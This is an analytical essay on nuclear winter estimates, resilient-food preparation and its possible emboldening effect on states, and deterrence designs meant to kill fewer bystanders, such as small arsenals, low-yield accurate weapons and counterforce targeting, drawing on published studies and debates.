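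Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces the disagreement to assumptions about how much burnable material a city contains and where the soot enters the climate model. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the amount of material burned made a large difference. At 10 kg per square metre, the fires had no global effect. At 160 kg, with fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the ground for about 4 years, rather than the 8 to 15 that others had found.

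When water vapour in a smoke column condenses, it also releases heat that pushes the column higher. The Los Alamos team simulated dry smoke, which may explain part of their result.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, which looks less sensible if even a successful first strike would starve the attacker. That conflict of interest is a reason to check the laboratories' work, but it doesn't make the work wrong, and the Livermore team did find cooling when it assumed enough fuel. A better criticism is that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code. The university research also has a weakness, which is that a small number of people produced most of it.

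In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The review committee did no modelling of its own and didn't choose between the two sides. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosion to the famine, and is greatest for the fires and for how people would respond. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's largest war, and it thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The figure of 5 billion is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

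The National Academies also want several teams to run the same scenarios on different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. For now, many papers rely on the same few simulations. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), which estimates extra deaths from skin cancer, reuses runs with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. Baum (2015), in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter*, notes that a Swiss group using a different climate model found similar effects from a small war. That finding supports the claim that soot would cool the climate, but it gives little evidence about whether the soot would rise high enough to cause that cooling.

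Xia's estimates could also be wrong for reasons unrelated to soot. They leave out the loss of fertiliser and fuel, which would make the famine worse, and new ways of producing food, which would make it milder. The case for preparing holds even if the estimates are quite doubtful. If the largest estimate has only a one in five chance of being right, the expected number of people left without food after a war on that scale is still about a billion.

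### Producing food with less sunlight

The quickest remedy is to divert animal feed to people. In the war with 16 million tonnes of soot, the food available in the United States would fall by 46% if farmers kept feeding their animals as usual, but by less than 1% if people ate half the feed grain. In the largest war, feed crops would fail too, so diverting feed would only reduce the fall in the world's food supply from 81% to 77%.

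Researchers have therefore looked for *resilient foods*, which people could still produce in the cold and dark. Farmers could move hardy crops towards the equator to replace crops that could no longer grow there in the cold. Simple greenhouses would keep tropical fields warmer. Seaweed needs no farmland, and the sea cools less than the land. Factories could grow *single-cell protein*, edible bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen and need no sunlight. García Martínez and Denkenberger (2025) review these options in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* and stress that countries would have to expand them very quickly and keep trading.

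Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, modelled the largest war scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot, and concluded that resilient foods and continued trade could together feed everyone. Most of the team work for ALLFED, which exists to promote such preparations. Their optimisation model looks for the best use of the available resources, so it gives a good idea of what is physically possible, but a frightened government might do much worse.

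Trade is the weakest part of the plan. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that many countries would lose 50 to 100% of their food imports after a severe loss of sunlight. That estimate reflects failed harvests in exporting countries, and governments could add to these losses by banning exports to protect their own people, as several did during the rice crisis of 2007–08. No government has a clear plan for preventing such bans after a nuclear war.

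No one has shown that crops would grow as models predict in the weak light after a nuclear war, because researchers did not calibrate the models for light that weak. ALLFED and Pennsylvania State University are running the first trials in growth chambers.

Storing more grain would avoid these problems, but storing enough for the whole world would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and buying it quickly would raise prices and leave more people hungry now. Plans, seed stocks and pilot factories cost far less, but they help only if people can use them before existing stores run out, probably within a year. A neutral country might reasonably do some of both, with a reserve large enough to last until the new food arrives.

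### Denkenberger's estimate of the emboldening effect

David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, and colleagues tried to estimate how states would respond to food preparation by looking at what happened when the expected death toll went *up*. The calculation has five steps:

1. Before scientists predicted nuclear winter in the early 1980s, people expected a nuclear war to kill hundreds of millions. Afterwards they expected billions. Perceived harm rose roughly tenfold, which the calculation treats as a rise of 1,000%.
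2. Between then and the end of the Cold War, nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20%.
3. The weapons that went would have hit places with fewer people and less to burn, so the damage the arsenals could do fell by only about 10%.
4. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives an *elasticity* of 0.01. For every 1% change in perceived harm, states change the destructive power of their arsenals by 0.01% in the opposite direction.
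5. Food preparation lowers the perceived harm, so states would keep slightly larger arsenals and cancel about 1% of its benefit.

A tenfold rise is strictly a 900% increase, and elasticities are unreliable over changes this large, but reversing the historical change gives a similar answer. Suppose food preparation cut the death toll by 90%, back to the level people had feared before, and arsenals then regained the destructive power they had lost. The toll would be about 11% of its original level instead of 10%, so the response would have cancelled just over 1% of the benefit.

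The estimate covers the size of arsenals but not the chance of war. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that leaders deciding whether to fight would hardly think about countries not on the target list. Evidence from war plans mostly supports this claim, at least for poor and distant countries.

### What nuclear winter changed in the 1980s

The calculation assumes that arsenals shrank because of concern about nuclear winter. Scientists hoped they would. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), the astronomer Carl Sagan concluded that the superpowers had to cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, which meant keeping only a small percentage of their weapons. He also argued that a first strike would be self-defeating, because smoke from the enemy's cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests.

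In the United States, people mostly used nuclear winter theory to support policies they already favoured. Rueter and Kalil (1991), in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found that hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear strikes, modernised weapons that would start fewer fires, and missile defence. Doves used it to argue for arms control, disarmament or relying on the threat of mutual destruction. A smaller group in the middle was more flexible. Rueter and Kalil also noted that the Pentagon had not adopted the changes some strategists proposed, and still wanted large warheads and planned to attack cities.

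The theory of nuclear winter seems more likely to have influenced Soviet policy than American policy. Ross reports that Mikhail Gorbachev took it far more seriously than the Reagan administration did. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. But he was speaking more than a decade later, and he had other strong reasons to cut weapons, including a failing economy. The number of warheads worldwide also kept rising until 1986, about three years after scientists announced the theory.

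Even if Gorbachev's memory was accurate, he may have been worried about Soviet citizens rather than foreigners. Soviet farmland lay far to the north, where the cooling would be severe, so he had good reason to fear famine at home. A Soviet programme to feed the country's own people might have weakened that fear, but food stores in Brazil would not have.

### Whether the history can support the estimate

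In a debate with Denkenberger on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic rejected the attempt to calculate the effect. The critic saw no good reason to attribute the 20% fall in arsenals to the idea of nuclear winter, and no way to know how the fall would have differed if governments had been preparing for famine. Fear of the worst outcome might also restrain leaders in ways they do not notice, for example by strengthening the feeling that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons.

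The first objection is right, and the error could go either way. If arsenals shrank for other reasons, leaders responded to the prospect of nuclear winter even less than Denkenberger assumed, and preparation would embolden them less too. But the early 1980s were years of military build-up. If arsenals would otherwise have kept growing, the prospect of nuclear winter may have held them back by much more than the 10% in the calculation.

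Preparation could still prevent most deaths even if states responded by making their arsenals much more destructive. If preparation cut deaths by 90%, as assumed earlier, but states doubled the damage their weapons could do, the toll would be 20% of its original level, and nearly nine-tenths of the benefit would remain. A realistic programme would save a much smaller share of people, so the same response could eliminate its benefit. A doubling in response to a modest programme seems very unlikely, though, because the Pentagon changed little when the expected toll rose tenfold.

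The worry that preparation would weaken leaders' restraint in a crisis is harder to answer. The critic could not imagine any evidence that would remove it, since nobody has a good method for measuring such effects. That is a reason for caution, but a poor reason to leave billions of people unprotected, and the critic accepted that food preparation looked cost-effective and achievable. The critic also worried that preparing for the aftermath would make people less determined to prevent the war, but was less concerned about programmes presented as protection against disasters in general. Denkenberger similarly points out that the same foods would help after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, which leaders do not cause.

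### Deadlier weapons to restore the threat

Another participant in these discussions compared food preparation to a missile shield. If the threat of mutual destruction keeps the peace and people learn to survive the famine, the participant argued, states might build more or larger weapons until destruction was certain again. They might even build cobalt bombs, hypothetical weapons designed to spread intense radiation that would last for years.

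Denkenberger replied that a state able to kill half its enemy's people does not need to starve the rest. A missile shield might also remove the threat of retaliation, which food cannot do because it does not stop warheads. This is a strong reply, because planners who judge an arsenal by its immediate destruction, as McNamara did, would not need more weapons to make up for a less deadly famine.

The reply would be weaker for a state that relied on global famine as a threat. A small nuclear power might warn that attacking it would starve everyone. It would then have a reason to resent food reserves anywhere, including in neutral countries, because the threat depends on frightening the whole world into restraining its enemies. No nuclear-armed state has openly adopted this strategy.

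### Neutral countries and nuclear-armed ones

Even if food security in neutral countries does not embolden the nuclear powers, it could make the neutral countries do less to prevent a war. Baum argues that nuclear winter gives every country a strong incentive to calm disputes between nuclear powers. A government confident of feeding its people might put less effort into foreign mediation, which has helped to end fighting between India and Pakistan. This effect is probably small, because a nuclear war would still leave the country with ruined trade, refugees and a much colder climate.

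Preparing for famine inside a nuclear-armed state is riskier than preparing elsewhere, because it protects people whose lives the state's leaders value. It could also save many of those people cheaply. Denkenberger and Pearce (2017), in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States*, assume a 0.3% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the country, which makes the yearly chance of starvation about 0.06%. They estimate that planning, research and development would cost at most $20,000 for each American life saved, while the country typically pays millions to save one.

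Such a programme could embolden an American president only if the president already feared famine. Leaders who give famine no thought could begin to fear it if the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, due to report in 2027, persuades governments that famine would reach their own people. Most nuclear-armed states do not seem eager for the panel's findings. Ross reports that China was the only one to vote for the study, while the United States abstained.

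An American programme to prepare for famine would also help in wars that the United States does not start. After a large war between India and Pakistan, Americans would face hunger even though their country had not fought, and the food they had prepared would not make Indian or Pakistani leaders noticeably bolder. But the same food would also be available in a confrontation with Russia, where it might make American leaders bolder.

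Nobody can fully separate the two kinds of preparation, because anyone can copy a published method of growing food, but donors can choose what to work on first. Seaweed farms and greenhouses in the tropics would mainly feed people in countries without nuclear weapons. Single-cell protein suits countries with plenty of natural gas and heavy industry, such as the United States and Russia. Export agreements among neutral countries in the southern hemisphere would help the nuclear powers even less. Australia would be a natural member, since its wheat might hold up even after the largest war, although its alliance with the United States could make it a target.

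## Deterrent threats designed to kill fewer people

Governments could design their nuclear threats so that a rival's leaders would still have something to fear but far fewer other people would die if deterrence failed. Some proposals limit the number of weapons, some limit their explosive power, and some change the targets. Rivals have more reason to react to any of these changes than to food preparation in a neutral country, which would save lives after a nuclear war without changing anyone's weapons.

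### Arsenals too small to cause nuclear winter

In *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, Baum (2015) looks for military forces that could meet the deterrence goals of today's nuclear states without risking a catastrophic nuclear winter. He proposes a worldwide limit of about 50 nuclear weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Baum set this number by judgment, starting from studies of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 such weapons. According to one analysis, such a war could put two billion people at risk of starvation, though later estimates of the famine are much lower. The studies did not predict the collapse of civilization, but they left out epidemics, further wars and other indirect effects. Baum argues that a permanent collapse would be so bad, for future generations as well as people alive today, that even a small chance of one is worth avoiding. He therefore set the limit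 well below 100, and would raise it if research showed that larger arsenals were safe.

A world with 50 nuclear weapons could have five to ten countries with five to ten weapons each. Every nuclear state except North Korea would have to cut its arsenal radically. Estimates of how many weapons a state needs for deterrence range from 10 to 1,700, and most fall between 100 and 500. Even if the nine nuclear states kept only ten weapons each, the total of 90 would exceed Baum's limit of 50. States with so few weapons would also probably aim them at cities, which produce more smoke than other targets.

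Very small arsenals are easier to destroy in a first strike. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of its rival's weapons, independently of the others, it has a 53% chance of destroying all of a six-weapon arsenal. If the rival had 300 weapons, about 30 would probably survive. Baum adds that inspections to enforce the limit could make the weapons more vulnerable, and that missile defences could stop the few that survived. Cheating would also matter more, since a state that hid six extra weapons would double its arsenal.

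Baum therefore considers other ways to deter an attack. Fast, accurate conventional missiles could threaten leaders or military sites. Neutron bombs release more of their energy as radiation and would start few fires if they exploded high enough. A nuclear explosion at an even higher altitude could damage electrical systems without burning a city. But conventional weapons favour the country with the stronger army, people can shelter from neutron bombs, and a government could break a promise to explode its weapons only at high altitude. Baum also suggested biological weapons. Critics rejected the idea, and Baum's *Debate Page* records that he came to see it as unpromising.

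That suggestion dominated the exchange in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*The winter-safe deterrence debate*, by Koblentz, Furmanski and colleagues). One critic, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, argued that if powerful states adopted a banned weapon, North Korea would have less reason to give up its nuclear weapons. Keeping them would be a competitive response to a measure meant to make war less deadly, and other frightening substitutes for nuclear weapons might provoke the same response.

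Baum replied that winter-safe deterrence was a "second-best solution". He would have preferred states to stop relying on threats of mass destruction, but he doubted they would do so soon. He added that states could combine several kinds of weapon, including a few nuclear ones, and asked governments not to act on the idea before someone had analysed it more thoroughly. A later journal symposium included *Discontent with Winter-Safe Deterrence* and *Denying Disarmament*. In *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk* (2015), Baum welcomed the criticism.

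The proposal would protect bystanders very well if states could carry it out. But it would do so by removing most of the weapons that leaders rely on, so it would affect much more than the people those leaders disregard.

### How much destruction is too much

In *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents*, Perkovich (2020) asks how many nuclear weapons are too many, whereas governments usually ask how many are enough to deter an enemy. He calls a deterrent "accountable" if a government can justify it in strategic, legal and environmental terms to everyone it might harm, including people in countries not involved in the war. It should also not make aggression more likely.

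Perkovich wants governments to commission studies of how the number, explosive power and targets of weapons affect the chance of nuclear winter. He would also ask every nuclear state whether its war plans follow the law of armed conflict. As an example, he imagines that no country has more than about 300 weapons, each with the lowest explosive power needed for its task. When he wrote, the United States had about 3,800 weapons in its stockpile and Russia about 4,490.

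If all nine nuclear states had 300 weapons each, the world would have 2,700, or 54 times Baum's limit. But the danger of nuclear winter depends heavily on what burns. Perkovich cites the climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Toon, who suggested that the United States and Russia keep about 200 weapons each and not aim them at cities or industrial areas.

Critics of small arsenals say that any number of weapons chosen for one is arbitrary. Perkovich replies that the same is true of large arsenals, since the United States and Russia have mostly sized theirs to balance each other. In 2013 the US government concluded that it could safely deploy up to a third fewer strategic weapons than its treaty with Russia allowed, but domestic politics ruled out a cut unless Russia made one too.

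Critics also say that a small arsenal has to threaten cities. Perkovich answers that planners could remove from their existing list the targets that would disappear as the rival cut its own forces, then choose the 300 most important of the rest. This is a good answer if most of the 300 weapons would survive an attack. A government that expected only 20 to survive would have a stronger reason to aim them at cities.

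Perkovich accepts that small arsenals would be vulnerable if rivals kept improving their missile defences and precise conventional weapons. The Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin thinks states would agree to manage these dangers only if they were working towards complete disarmament. Perkovich hopes international pressure could be enough. He also points out that the seven states with smaller arsenals had not suffered major aggression, but recognises that they may not have faced enemies both able and willing to attack them.

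China has not led the way to lower numbers, although he thought it might because it had a small arsenal and a tradition of restraint. If the United States now cut its arsenal to 300 warheads, it would have about half as many as China, by the estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025).

Perkovich quotes two American officials on how the prospect of global harm might affect deterrence. Linton Brooks, who once ran the US nuclear weapons complex, said he could see that the southern hemisphere would suffer, "but not how it mattered to the deterrence mission". Franklin Miller, a longtime nuclear policy official, saw a risk that Putin would dare the United States to cause a nuclear winter, leaving the country "self-deterred".

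Brooks's remark fits the view that planners give little weight to bystanders. Miller worries that one side might start to care about global harm while the other did not, and so be the first to back down in a confrontation. If the American arsenal were too small to cause a nuclear winter, the dare would be much less effective, though a large Russian retaliation could still cause one.

### Threatening regimes and armies

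Tailored deterrence changes the targets but does not require a smaller arsenal. Payne, Harvey and colleagues (2023), in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for “Tripolar” Deterrence*, argue that the United States should threaten what Russian and Chinese leaders value most: their military power, political control and possibly their own lives. They say this has been American policy under both parties for more than four decades.

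In their view, authoritarian leaders treat ordinary people as expendable, so a threat to cities may not deter them. Part of their evidence is that Mao reportedly called the loss of hundreds of millions of Chinese lives "no great loss". But Mao may have been trying to look impossible to frighten, and his attitude is weak evidence of how China's present leaders think.

Payne and colleagues argue more persuasively that an enemy may not believe an American threat to destroy Russian cities in defence of an ally. They also reject the claim that aiming at cities would save money, because the United States would need larger conventional forces to make up for a nuclear threat that nobody believed.

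They also say that avoiding cities could save many millions of lives. But Perkovich notes that the United States and Russia aim at least hundreds of weapons at military targets in or near cities, so the benefit depends on which bases planners choose and how powerful the weapons are.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) that a "counterforce-only" policy, which targets only military forces, requires an arsenal large enough that the weapons surviving an attack could destroy hundreds of protected military sites. They think this policy will probably lead to an arms race between the United States, Russia and China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) quotes their proposal that the United States reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting civilians, which applies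 even when retaliating for a major attack on the American homeland.

On this argument, a rule that spares civilians can cause a competitive response. If China builds 300 silos, a country that aims at missiles has 300 more targets, while one that aims at cities has no more. Payne and colleagues reply that Russia and China are arming to support expansionist aims and would not stop if the United States changed its targets. Even if they are right, the United States would still be under pressure to add warheads for the new silos.

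The law also limits threats against leaders. Sagan and Weiner (2021) argue that it permits attacks on officials in the military chain of command or directly involved in the fighting, but not on an entire political leadership or the membership of a ruling party.

### Why accuracy allows smaller explosions

A weapon that lands closer to its target can destroy it with a smaller explosion. As a rough rule, the distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its *yield*, or explosive power. The yield needed therefore depends on the cube of the distance by which the weapon misses:

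new yield = old yield × (new miss distance ÷ old miss distance)³

Suppose a weapon that typically misses by 400 metres needs a yield of 320 kilotons, equivalent to 320,000 tons of TNT, to destroy its target. If engineers cut the miss to 100 metres, the required yield falls by a factor of 64, to 5 kilotons, and the area exposed to any given level of blast falls by a factor of 16. If people were spread evenly around the target, about a sixteenth as many would die from the blast.

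Real weapons have improved by much more than this. Sagan and Weiner compare the Polaris A-1 missile of 1960 with the modern American B61-12 bomb. Polaris carried a 600-kiloton warhead, and half the time it would have missed by more than 5,900 feet. The B61-12 typically lands within 100 feet of its target, and its crew can reportedly reduce its yield to about 0.3 kilotons, 2% of the Hiroshima bomb's.

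Under the cube rule, the improvement in accuracy from Polaris to the B61-12 would cut the required yield from 600 kilotons to about three tons. That is about the power of the largest American conventional bomb. Lieber and Press (2016) put that bomb's power at three to five tons in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*. They still think nuclear weapons are much more reliable against protected targets, because jamming or bad weather can reduce accuracy and a conventional bomb has to hit the target directly.

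Smaller explosions also make it easier to avoid fallout. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that an accurate low-yield weapon could explode high enough to avoid fallout and still destroy a protected target.

### Estimates of deaths from strikes on silos

In 2009 Lieber and Press modelled an American strike with accurate low-yield weapons on the roughly 20 missile silos China was then thought to have. *The Counterforce Fantasy*, Lodal's critical response, reports that they found a better than 95% chance of destroying all the silos with fewer than 700 deaths. In the same exchange, Lieber and Press said deaths would stay below 1,000 even if the silos were considerably stronger than they had assumed.

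Estimates for more powerful weapons are thousands of times higher:

| Targets | Weapons | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 Chinese silos | Accurate, low-yield | Fewer than 1,000 |
| 370 Chinese silos | Two of about 300 kilotons on each | About half of Beijing's 21 million people could die, with tens of millions across China at risk |
| American silos | A large Soviet attack | 2 million to 20 million |

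The figures for the 370 silos come from *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (2023), and Inkstick describes the weapons assumed. The American figures come from *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for the US Congress. In both cases, fallout would be a main cause of death.

The Chinese estimates cover different numbers of silos, but this explains only a small part of the gap. At 700 deaths per 20 silos, a low-yield attack on 370 silos would kill about 13,000 people. This figure is crude, since some of the new silos may be closer to towns, but it suggests that yield and the height of the explosions matter far more than the number of targets.

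The low estimate is less convincing as a forecast of a real attack. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Ivan Oelrich objected that a small explosion produces a shorter blast, which needs a higher pressure to wreck a silo. Lieber and Press replied that their assumptions were conservative. The critics also pointed out that the most accurate weapons were bombs and cruise missiles, which arrive slowly. An attack by the 20 American B-2 bombers would require several waves over some hours, and China might launch some of its missiles before the attack ended. Lieber and Press agreed that the most accurate weapons were not the fastest, and wanted the next generation to be both accurate and fast.

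### Weapons that spare cities can threaten missiles

A weapon accurate enough to destroy a command post without destroying the surrounding city may also be accurate enough to destroy a missile silo. The rival's leaders value their missiles and their own safety, so they have strong reasons to respond to this part of the policy.

Accuracy has already made silos much more vulnerable. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, advise the United States to build on this advantage and avoid reducing its arsenal. They estimate the chance that one American warhead would destroy a strong silo:

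| American missile | 1985 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Launched from land | 54% | 74% |
| Launched from a submarine | 9% | 80% |

Even if each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, firing one at each of 20 silos would leave about four standing on average. If two warheads are aimed at each silo and succeed or fail independently, each silo has a 96% chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 20 is only 44%. An attacker would have good reason to hesitate at those odds, but so would the defender to worry, since its retaliation might depend on one or two missiles.

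Hiding missiles on trucks or submarines avoids this problem only while they stay hidden. Lieber and Press expect better sensors, data processing and artificial intelligence (AI) to make nuclear forces harder to protect, especially for countries with rich, technologically advanced enemies. Gentzel and Southey suggest that AI could also help countries conceal their weapons. But if an enemy finds a way to locate hidden weapons, a force that seemed safe can quickly become vulnerable, perhaps without its owner knowing.

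Finding mobile missiles has been very hard. James Acton, responding to Lieber and Press's 2009 article, pointed out that the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991 without confirming that it had destroyed a single mobile one. Sensors have improved greatly since then. Ludvik accepts the general trend but notes that Lieber and Press's analysis of North Korea's roads cannot be applied directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how vulnerable modern submarines are.

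A state that fears for its missiles can build more of them or protect them better. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, explains that strengthening a silo to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch instead of 300 could make a moderately accurate missile useless against it. He found that the United States lost much of its ability to destroy Soviet missiles from the mid-1970s onward, as the Soviet Union added warheads and strengthened its silos. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes Chinese strategists as increasingly worried about American non-nuclear weapons. China has rushed to build silos, but the article calculates that only a small part of its force would survive an American first strike.

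Building takes years, so in a crisis "use it or lose it" pressure matters more. Defense Priorities notes that smaller nuclear states have an incentive to "go early and go massively". Acton argued that better American counterforce weapons would encourage an enemy to launch more missiles in its first attack, leaving fewer for the United States to destroy. The stronger side also has a reason to hurry because, as Global Security Review's *Nuclear Damage Limitation in an Era of Great Power Competition* explains, a strike works best early in a crisis, before the enemy has dispersed and hidden its missiles.

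Conventional weapons do not remove these pressures. Baum warns that a fast conventional missile could look like a nuclear one on radar and prompt a nuclear response. Russia and China also fear that the United States could someday use thousands of such missiles to destroy most of their nuclear forces, then rely on missile defences to stop the rest. Conventional weapons could worsen this fear because an attacker could start such a war without using nuclear weapons first.

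Payne and colleagues reply that the United States can threaten military targets without being able to disarm Russia or China, and that American leaders have repeatedly said they do not seek that ability. They add that deterrence has survived decades of this policy. Ludvik offers some support for their confidence, finding that no past crisis between a small nuclear state and a great power able to strike first ended in a disarming attack, partly because of conventional deterrence, alliances and norms.

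But Lieber and Press argue that the United States is deliberately seeking the ability to defeat other countries' nuclear forces with submarine hunting, missile defence, cyberattacks and precise weapons. They support this effort, yet call it "inherently threatening" to the countries it is aimed at. A cautious Chinese planner would probably give more weight to these capabilities than to American assurances.

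### Whether smaller weapons are easier to use

Gentzel recognises that a less destructive threat is easier to believe and to carry out. Lieber and Press argue that a president needs ways to respond to a limited nuclear attack without killing millions of civilians. Garlauskas, Park and Imai (2026), in *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia*, think that a nuclear-armed enemy losing a war against the United States is more likely to launch such an attack than to accept defeat, unless something deters it. If so, a president may well have to decide how to respond to one.

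Some critics fear that leaders would use low-yield weapons too readily. Perkovich replies that even a 5-kiloton weapon would cause immense destruction in a city, and that no critic would argue in principle for making weapons deadlier. But the first point does not apply to a strike on a silo in open country. Ludvik thinks a first strike becomes much more attractive, especially in a crisis, if it could destroy an enemy's arsenal with few civilian deaths.

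How much this matters depends on what happens after the strike. Suppose, using invented figures, an attack with large weapons would kill one million people directly and an attack with small ones would kill 1,000. Either might lead to a general nuclear war that killed another 100 million.

| Chance of a general war after the strike | Expected deaths, large weapons | Expected deaths, small weapons | Rise in the chance of a strike that cancels the benefit |
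|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 2 million | About 1 million | 2 times |
| 10% | 11 million | About 10 million | 1.1 times |

Small weapons would be far better than large ones if a strike could never lead to a wider war. But if a strike had even a 10% chance of causing one, making leaders just a tenth more likely to strike would cancel the whole benefit. A small strike might be less likely to escalate than a large one, which would strengthen the case for low yields, but it could alarm an enemy just as much if it destroyed the same missiles.

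Nobody knows how likely escalation is. Perkovich quotes General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that a large exercise in 2018 ended in global nuclear war, as such exercises did every time. Exercises are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, and Hyten said the command had been organised around escalation and needed to give the president more ways out of it. Still, these results are a reason to doubt estimates that count only deaths from the first strike.

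### Sparing leaders and nuclear forces

A government could keep precise weapons but promise not to aim them at the rival's leaders or nuclear forces. Acton suggested that the United States promise not to overthrow North Korea's government unless North Korea used nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This would give North Korea's leaders a strong reason not to use them. Lieber and Press also want to leave enemy leaders a "golden parachute", because leaders who expect to be jailed or killed if they lose have little reason to hold back.

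Tailored deterrence that threatens leaders restrains them only if they believe they will be safe as long as they show restraint. A campaign that bombs their headquarters from the first day removes that reason for restraint, however few civilians it kills.

Sparing leaders would have a military disadvantage. Acton, like Lieber and Press, recognises that American forces try to disable enemy command posts early because it helps them win. If they left those posts alone, the war might last longer and kill more soldiers and civilians. A longer war also leaves more time for accidents, as Schram's model suggests.

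A state that spares a rival's nuclear forces leaves the rival with missiles that could kill millions of the state's own people. Global Security Review considers this an acceptable risk in return for greater stability in a crisis, and argues that the United States deterred attacks on its vital interests throughout the Cold War with only a modest ability to limit damage to itself. Payne and colleagues do not want a disarming capability either, but they want to keep threatening a rival's military power. The rival may find it hard to tell a modest capability from the start of a larger one.

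A limit on the number of missiles would be easier to believe than a promise about what they would target. Suppose two rivals have 300 single-warhead missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each silo. If the attacker fired its entire arsenal, it would destroy only 150 silos and have no missiles left, while its rival would still have 150. Under such a limit, making the warheads less powerful would save lives without making a disarming attack possible.

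But a country that can already strike first would have to give up that advantage, and allies who rely on its protection might object. The rivals would also have to limit the number of warheads on each missile, since 30 missiles with ten warheads each carry as many as 300 missiles with one each. Inspectors could check those numbers, but Perkovich thinks they probably could not check explosive yields, so each side would have to reduce its yields without knowing whether the other had done the same.
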